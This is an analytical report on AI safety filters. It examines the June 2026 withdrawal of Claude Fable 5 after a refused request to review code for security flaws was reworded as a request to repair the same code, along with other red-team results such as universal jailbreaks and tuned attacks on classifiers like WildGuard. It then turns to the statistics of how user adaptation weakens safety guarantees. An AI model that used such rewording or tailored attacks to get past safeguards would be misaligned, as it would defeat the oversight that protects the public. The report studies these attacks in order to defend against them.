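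The report also helps explain why old jailbreaks are a poor test of a new model. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The underlying ideas still worked on two of the four models. A detector that recognises old prompts could therefore score well on them and still miss new versions of the same ideas.

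None of the 1,000 random combinations tested worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out universal jailbreaks, even of the kind tested. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so hundreds of thousands could work. They also excluded attacks that use a model's replies to improve the next attempt, which anyone can try by hand after a refusal.

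## Claude Fable 5: reworded requests and the June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because researchers had reworded a refused request about software flaws and got an answer. US officials saw this as a failure of the model's safety filter, while many security experts thought the model had done what it should. FAR.AI tested the model in July, just after it came back on sale, and found no universal jailbreak, which would have been a much broader problem than the one that led to the withdrawal.

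### How the filter routed requests

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that only a small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, for defensive work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous uses.

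Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that these classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though people who work in security probably saw it far more often.

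Anthropic deliberately set the filter to flag some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin makes the filter less likely to miss harmful requests. With the margin, a user who gets only slightly past the filter is also unlikely to get a harmful answer.

In a later post, Anthropic sorted security requests into four classes.

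| Class | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
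| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

### What testers had found before the release

CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that by January 2026 testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. In February, the UK's AISI developed an automated attack that made jailbreaks easier to find. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

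The January result came five months before Fable 5, which was tested separately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's own teams, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. CNAS adds that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked for only a narrow range of requests, but CNAS does not give its range.

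Anthropic had warned at the release that the filter probably could not stop every jailbreak, and it expected someone to find a universal one eventually. The finding that led to the withdrawal was not a universal jailbreak, so it did not contradict the test results.

### From withdrawal to return

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, said the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

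On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. It also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, telling officials about significant jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the extra filtering as part of an agreement with the government.

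The events that led to the directive are less certain. Anthropic has confirmed that the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X. Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who say that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. One official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government had given no earlier sign that it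 saw Fable 5 as a security threat.

The government's motives are also unclear. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the directive to a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. Others suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any link.

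### Whether the rewording was a bypass

Fable 5 refused a request to review code for security flaws but answered a request to repair the same code.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises Sacks's post, in which he described this as a bypass of the guardrails that separate a consumer product from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the directive "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious.

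Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report and disagreed. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that defenders need a model to repair code, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

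Anthropic gave Moussouris the report. She says the company did not pay her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of other specialists signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed had not yet read the report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found.

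Anthropic's position lies between these two. It accepts that the rewording got past the filter, but says the reworded requests reached only the safety margin, where the filter blocks low-risk work as a precaution. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

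Anthropic was testing its own defence, but the open letter also says that other models can reproduce the results. This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the rewording might have produced. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. If weaker models can find all of these, the test can't show whether Fable 5 would also have revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the danger Sacks had in mind.

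None of these public accounts describes a test on harder flaws, which would have been more informative. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no figures from those tests.

Sacks described a demand to fix one bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) lists a much stronger demand, ensuring that nobody can jailbreak Anthropic's models, as "one option" for settling the dispute, but notes that this may be impossible. Anthropic argued that even withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases if applied to every company. The government lifted the controls without getting a jailbreak-proof model.

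### The same words from defenders and attackers

An engineer repairing a company's code and an attacker who has obtained a copy of it can send a model the same request and receive the same answer. A filter that checks only the request and the answer therefore cannot distinguish between them. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for high-risk work, where it says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

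In strategic classification terms, rewording a request to sound more innocent has a manipulation cost close to zero, provided the new wording still gets the attacker what they want. An attacker who asks for a repair may give up very little, unlike the spammers who had to delete their links.

Defenders with a legitimate reason to look for flaws also reword their requests after a refusal. This report counts that as gaming the filter, because they change the wording without changing their purpose. But accepting the reworded request is the correct decision, as is lending to a creditworthy borrower who opened new credit lines to raise their score.

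A constructed example shows what this does to the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests a day, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers, worded in three ways:

| Wording | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for attack code | 100 | 60 |
| Asks to find flaws | 1,800 | 30 |
| Asks to repair code | 8,000 | 10 |

The developer can block only requests for attack code, or widen the filter to cover the other wordings too. Suppose also that, after release, half of the attackers the filter blocks can get what they need by switching to a wording it allows.

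| Filter blocks | False positive rate | False negative rate in testing | False negative rate after attackers reword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack code | 1% | 40% | 70% |
| Attack code and finding flaws | 19% | 10% | 55% |
| All three | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In testing, widening the filter to cover requests to find flaws blocks 1,800 more defenders and stops 30 more attackers, a ratio of 60 defenders to each attacker. After attackers reword their requests, the wider filter stops only 15 more of them than the narrow one, so the ratio doubles to 120. If half of the blocked defenders also reword successfully, the ratio returns to 60, but the wider filter then blocks fewer people in both groups. Blocking all three wordings stops every attacker but leaves defenders with no help.

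Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes each false positive less harmful, because the defender still gets an answer. But the developer needs information beyond the text, such as proof of who the user is, to tell defenders from attackers. Anthropic plans to rely more on such proof, and already limits Mythos 5 to approved organisations.

Faking an identity is harder than rewording a request, but people can get around identity checks too. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. Requiring approval also excludes many honest users. Moussouris expects that most of the organisations with the greatest need for AI's help will never qualify for Mythos.

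### What the new filter cost

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That rate applies to one technique, and detectors trained on known jailbreaks go out of date as users find new ones. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She adds that attackers can use foreign models or ones that anyone can download.

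Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. In the case described in the report, the new filter therefore slows defenders down while barely limiting attackers. It could still be worthwhile if the same rewording would have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 can do more than Opus 4.8.

Some false positives come from wording that defenders and attackers share. Others occur because a filter has learned the boundary between harmless and harmful requests badly, and better training can remove those. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. The new version flagged far fewer harmless requests and, in Anthropic's checks, still generally caught the harmful ones.

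When Anthropic released new models in September, it announced 85% fewer filter interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Without the filter's false negative rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate filter and how much from a more permissive one.

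### Grading and reporting jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

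- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the score is too low, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at level 0. The Amazon finding would probably be level 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

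The first criterion depends on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall as other models improve, even if attackers are becoming more capable.

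Who does the grading also matters, since a developer has a commercial interest in a low score. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the risk. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks or a withdrawal. Under this arrangement, a public body would have made the comparison with other models that Anthropic made itself in June. CNAS would also grade whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, which Anthropic's four criteria do not score separately.

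Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that passes security findings to companies, for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should help Anthropic learn of new jailbreaks sooner, but only those that people choose to report.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers use and how they test them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic and called for guardrails on AI in the same essay.

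## How a guarantee given at release weakens as users adapt

The search that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 gave one kind of guarantee. Developers can also offer a measured failure rate, a proof over a defined set of inputs, or a promise to monitor the model and repair it. Each depends on a different assumption about what users will do after release, and users who adapt can make that assumption false even if the test or proof was sound.

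### A measured failure rate

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 3,000 requests drawn independently from its expected traffic, and none of them gets a harmful answer. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The developer can therefore report with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails on at most 0.1% of requests. (A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

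On a service with a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. Ordinary sampling can't measure much rarer failures, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls it infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it usually gets a refusal, and extrapolate from the ten highest estimates. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

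That method extends a test to a larger number of similar requests. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and their simulated adversaries do not adapt.

Suppose one form of prompt gets a harmful answer 60% of the time but makes up only 0.01% of traffic at release, while all other requests get one 0.1% of the time. The 3,000 tests have about a one in six chance of exposing this form. Users who discover it keep using it and pass it on, so its share of traffic doubles every week.

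| Weeks after release | Prompt's share of traffic | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 7 | 1.28% | 0.87% |
| 8 | 2.56% | 1.63% |
| 10 | 10.24% | 6.23% |

After seven weeks, the prompt adds 0.77 percentage points (60% of 1.28%) to the failure rate, and everything else adds 0.10. The chatbot now fails almost nine times as often as the developer reported, although it responds to each prompt exactly as it did in testing. Testing a fresh sample every week would reveal the increase, but the rate measured in week 7 would be only about half the true rate by week 8.

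A random sample counts each prompt according to how often people used it at the time of the test. Users who keep what works then shift towards the prompts on which the model fails most. Players of Tensor Trust did this when they reused attacks that had beaten them. If the use of each prompt grows in proportion to 1 + sp, where p is its success rate and s is how strongly users favour success, the overall failure rate rises in one round by

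s × (variance of p) / (1 + s × average p).

The test measures the average of p, but the variance of p largely determines how fast the failure rate grows. Consider two chatbots that both fail 0.1% of the time. On one, every prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, so users gain nothing by copying a prompt that worked once. On the other, 1 prompt in 1,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do, so copying could eventually push the failure rate close to 100%. A developer can tell these chatbots apart by trying each prompt many times, but not by trying each one once.

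### How far the failure rate can rise

There is a general limit on the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A failure is an event, so for a model that stays the same,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + total variation distance.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) applies this limit to conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one, say, 90% of the time. If the data change, this percentage falls by at most the total variation distance.

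In the example above, the prompt's share grows by 1.27 percentage points in seven weeks, so the failure rate can rise by at most 1.27 points. It rises by 0.76 points because the prompt doesn't always work. In the pass-mark example, a fifth of the population moved and errors rose from 0% to 20%, which is the largest rise possible for a shift of that size.

This limit is of little use for rare failures. To guarantee that a failure rate of 0.1% will not more than double, a developer would need to know that the distance will stay below 0.1%, meaning that no more than about 1 request in 1,000 changes. The developer can't know this in advance. Measuring the distance afterwards is also hard for text, because most prompts are unique, so two samples of ordinary traffic would barely overlap.

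### A red-team search that finds nothing

Red teams try to make a model fail, so their results are better evidence about deliberate attacks than a random sample is. But a search that finds no failures is reassuring only if attackers won't search much harder, or in different places, after release.

By January 2026, testers had spent 1,700 hours searching for a universal jailbreak without finding one. If every hour of searching had the same chance of success, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 570 hours. If the true rate were one per 5,700 hours, the testers would have had a 74% chance of finding nothing. But if 10,000 users each searched for an hour after release, there would be an 83% chance that at least one succeeded, and that person could share the jailbreak with everyone else.

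Users can also tailor their attacks to a finished filter. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that the filter WildGuard correctly classified 99.7% of harmful prompts under a standard automated attack, but only 22.0% when researchers tuned the attack to fool it. Tuning required access to the filter's internals, which most users don't have. But attackers may not need that access if the filter wasn't trained on their kind of jailbreak. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that the success rate of filters such as LlamaGuard fell as low as 12% on such jailbreaks.

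Finding no universal jailbreak is also a narrower result than finding no failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, each confirmed by at least four of five judges. Successful attacks worked within the first one or two steps. The later Fable 5.1 gave 1,282 harmful answers to half as many families of attack, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

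### A proof over a defined set of inputs

A proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proven barrier between the text a model reads and the power to authorise actions. Attackers who adapted to the system tried 12 times to authorise an action and failed every time, even when they had full information.

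The same system's defence against misleading instructions had no such proof. It stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The 87% figure comes from only 30 scenarios, so the difference could be due to chance.

Users can submit inputs that a valid proof doesn't cover, though they can't make the proof itself false. If a developer proves that a filter's decision stays the same when someone changes up to three words, an attacker can rewrite the whole sentence. Proofs that depend on how people behave are more fragile. The pass mark of 0.7, for example, produced no errors only while scores were hard to raise.

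### A promise to monitor and repair

A developer can instead accept that safeguards will weaken and promise to respond in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies this approach to a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Here, a red team keeps attacking the assistant after release and also looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer uses the time the team needs to get past the safeguards to estimate the risk. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

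Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary placeholder and use a simulation to check whether it would be short enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need a long time to carry out an attack.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, or when, but a widely shared jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The developer also has to learn of the jailbreak quickly. Shen and colleagues found one group of jailbreaks that took more than 100 days to spread beyond Discord. If the red team missed a jailbreak for that long, the risk could cross the limit before the month for repairs had begun. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably would not work for harms that happen faster than a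 developer can respond.

The speed of repair matters as much as the speed of detection. A prompt whose use doubles weekly grows 16-fold in four weeks but only 10% in a day. If the developer in the earlier example notices the prompt in week 4, when the failure rate is 0.20%, and takes four weeks to block it, the rate reaches 1.63% before the block. Fast repair may be feasible for known kinds of attack. The method in *AdaptiveGuard* took a median of two updates to stop every test attack of a new kind. Those attacks stayed the same while the filter learned, but users whose prompt stops working can look for another.

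### Loosening a rule in safe steps

Developers can also start with a very strict rule and relax it gradually. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, show how to do this without exceeding a chosen failure rate at any stage, with high probability. A bank, for example, could start by lending to nobody, which guarantees no defaults. At each stage it uses the latest data to estimate the failure rate under a slightly looser threshold, and moves only if

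estimated rate + sampling margin + τ × (size of the step) ≤ limit.

The last term on the left allows for people's reaction to the change. Suppose the limit is 5%, the estimated rate is 2% and the sampling margin is 1%, which leaves 2 percentage points for the reaction. With τ = 0.2, the bank can loosen its threshold by 0.1, since the reaction then adds at most 2 points. With τ = 0.5, the reaction to the same change could add 5 points, so the bank has to loosen the threshold by less.

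The guarantee holds only if τ is larger than people's true sensitivity to the threshold. Li and colleagues concede that this sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest using knowledge of the problem to estimate its range. If loosening the threshold slightly lets through one jailbreak that thousands of people then adopt, even a large τ could be too small. Anthropic also started out strict with Fable 5 and later announced fewer filter interventions, but it has not published a limit on how strongly users might react.

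### Whether retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. This movement is the average distance that cases would have to travel to turn one dataset into the other. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) curves upwards around its lowest point. When the loss curves sharply, small changes in the data don't move the best model far. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

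Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the chance of heads moves by a tenth as much as the forecast, so ε is 0.1. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so each round leaves a tenth of the gap, which shrinks from 2.2 percentage points to 0.22 and then 0.022.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so a forecaster who retrains alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) reports a simulation with credit data in which retraining similarly alternated between two classifiers.

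The condition could hold for behaviour like that of the Kenyan phone users, who responded roughly in proportion to the reward, but a shared jailbreak can break it. Suppose a filter gives each prompt a risk score and blocks those that score at or above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.801, a jailbreak that scores 0.800 gets through and makes up 1.28% of traffic. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.800, and everyone who used the jailbreak switches to one that scores 0.300. The average score moves by 0.0064, more than six times the 0.001 change in the threshold. An even smaller change in the threshold could have had the same effect, so no finite ε describes this response.

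Real responses are often smoother than that. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that American credit scores in 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cut-off for cheaper loans. Scores in New York's school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted them during grading, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed the process. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore model each person as responding to a slightly different version of the rule. These individual errors spread out the people who would otherwise cluster at the threshold, so stable points exist again.

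That blurring depends on people making different errors. Thousands of users who copy one prompt respond the same way, so their errors do not average out. Jailbreak users also remember what they have learned. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, deploying the same model twice must produce the same data, but a developer who restored an old filter would face users who now know more ways past it. The condition therefore probably does not hold for jailbreaks, except perhaps while a prompt is spreading slowly.

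Mahrous and Di Pietro find a similar threshold for their coverage guarantee. They write L for the most the total variation distance can grow per unit of change in the model. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible at the stable point, but it requires about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would if nobody reacted, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9.

If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every case without sometimes giving the useless answer that anything is possible. The proof compares two worlds: in the first, the chance of an event is always slightly above the forecast, and in the second, it is always slightly below. The data from the two worlds look almost identical, but retraining drives the forecast close to 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second.

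### Learning a rule before anyone responds

A developer who knows in advance how people will respond may not need to retrain. Kirev and colleagues show that in several settings, knowing how each rule changes the data lets a developer choose a nearly optimal rule from data collected before release. When inputs can change as well as outcomes, they also require that no kind of case becomes more than M times as common as before.

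A new jailbreak violates this second requirement, because its share before release was zero. Even the prompt in the earlier example, which went from 0.01% to 1.28% of traffic, requires M to be at least 128. The error in Kirev and colleagues' guarantee is proportional to M divided by the square root of the number of examples, so keeping the same precision with M = 128 would take about 16,000 times as many examples as with M = 1.

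More data also can't make up for not knowing how users respond. Kirev and colleagues describe one kind of response with four numbers. If the developer knows only a range for each number, and the widths of these ranges add up to 0.2, then every learning method has cases where, with probability at least one half, its error is at least 5 percentage points above the best possible.

Guarantees can hold up better when people respond by improving. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a hiring test where everyone whose skill is above a true threshold can do the job, and everyone can raise their real skill by up to r. An employer who sets the pass mark anywhere from the true threshold to r above it makes no errors, because everyone who passes is qualified and every qualified person can improve enough to pass. The employer therefore only has to get close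 to the true threshold, whereas learning from a limited sample almost always leaves some error when people don't improve.

This favours cautious rules. People wrongly rejected by a strict rule can still improve and pass, but a rule that accepts some unqualified people lets others pass without becoming qualified. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) extends the analysis to rules that learn from one case at a time. But improvement doesn't always help. Attias and colleagues construct a problem in which a single unqualified point is hidden inside the qualified range. Half the population can move anywhere, and in the worst case they all move to that point, so every method has an expected error of at least 25%.

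### Relying on causes

Developers can encourage improvement by using only features that cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a classifier can reach zero error once people adapt enough.

Suppose, for example, that borrowers repay a loan if their income plus any help from their family comes to at least $50,000 a year. Family help is either nothing or $10,000, and the bank can't see it. People who earn $50,000 or more always repay, people who earn less than $40,000 never do, and those in between repay only if their family helps. The bank lends only to people who earn at least $50,000, so at first it wrongly rejects some of the middle group. If everyone can and will earn another $10,000 to get a loan, the whole middle group reaches $50,000 and repays. The bank then rejects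 only people who would have defaulted.

If the bank also used postcodes, because people in wealthy areas more often have family help, an applicant could give a relative's address instead of earning more, get the loan and then default.

The theorem holds only if the causal features and the hidden factor fully determine the outcome, and increasing a causal feature never makes the outcome worse. A limited improvement must also be enough to secure a good outcome whatever the hidden factor is, and people must be willing to make that improvement. If people are willing to raise their income by at most $6,000, the bank still rejects those who earn between $40,000 and $44,000 and would have repaid with their family's help.

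If chance affects repayment at every income, no rule can avoid all errors. For this case, Góis and colleagues prove the weaker result that the loss of the best causal classifier stays below a fixed limit after people adapt, while the loss of one that uses other features can grow without limit. The causal classifier leaves out useful information, so it may be less accurate if few people adapt. The paper's experiments used synthetic or partly synthetic data.

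Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) show in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that a deployer's rule can use some consequences of the outcome as well as its causes, provided that people can't manipulate those consequences. For two common kinds of user goal, such a rule does at least as well as one that uses causes alone. The deployer needs to know which features people can change, but not exactly how they will change them. Most of the blood tests in the French heart-transplant score are consequences that people can't manipulate.

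### Whether refusal has a causal feature

A model that refuses dangerous requests has to predict whether an answer would contribute to harm. The wording of a request is mostly a symptom of what the user wants, and it is easy to change. The content of the answer is closer to a cause of harm, because an attacker can't use information that the answer doesn't contain. A filter that checks answers is therefore harder to game than one that checks only the wording of requests, since evading it can mean giving up useful content, as Apontador's spammers did when they deleted their links. Piet and colleagues built their monitor on this idea.

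There is some evidence that it helps. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* proposes a filter that reads the chatbot's own probabilities for the first word or word fragment of its answer. To fool the filter, an attacker must change those probabilities and still get a harmful answer. Under a tuned attack, the filter's accuracy fell from 100% to 48%, which is better than WildGuard's fall to 22% but still far from a guarantee.

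Harm depends on both the content of an answer and who receives it, as in the dispute over Fable 5, and the filter can't detect who that is. In the loan example, a higher income removed the uncertainty about a borrower's family. Rewording a request to find software flaws can't do the same unless it also removes what a defender needs. The zero-error theorem therefore doesn't apply to such requests.

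Some requests are harmless to answer no matter who asks, and others are for information that no ordinary user legitimately needs. A content filter could handle both kinds reliably, as long as users can't disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

### Hold-out groups

To measure how much adaptation has weakened a guarantee, a deployer must separate the changes its model causes from those that would have happened anyway. One way is to keep some people outside the model's influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for hospitals. Doctors receive risk scores for most patients but not for a hold-out group, who can still get the same treatments. Developers then retrain the model on the hold-out group alone, because its outcomes reflect the risk under ordinary care.

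Suppose a hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients a year. Without a risk score, 20% of them have a heart attack. When doctors see the score and treat them, 12% do. A model retrained on the treated patients estimates their risk at 12%. If doctors treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 15%, they stop treating this group, and 80 more patients a year have heart attacks. Withholding the score for 100 of the 1,000 patients and retraining the model on those 100 prevents this mistake, but about 8 of them have heart attacks that doctors could have prevented by seeing the score.

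The ethical objection is that doctors owe each patient the best care they can give, and the hold-out patients go without a useful score for the benefit of others. Asking for consent respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be less accurate for groups who rarely volunteer. Holding out whole hospitals or regions gives everyone in one place the same care, but makes that care depend on where a patient lives. Chislett and colleagues favour random selection on statistical grounds, and argue that a more accurate model benefits patients as a whole. They accept that a hold-out group may be unjustifiable, even with consent, if its members could be seriously harmed.

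Hold-out groups are harder to use when people change their inputs. An employer who sends a random tenth of applications to human readers learns little about adaptation if all the applicants expected an AI reader, because they all wrote for one. The employer would have to vary what it tells applicants before they apply. The Kenyan experiment avoided this problem by telling some participants each week that they would receive a flat payment whatever they did.

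A true hold-out group for a safety filter would be users with no filter, which is hard to defend when the filter guards against weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could instead release a filter update to a random half of accounts a few days before the rest, and compare how the two groups' prompts change. This comparison would understate adaptation if users in the first group shared new jailbreaks with the second.
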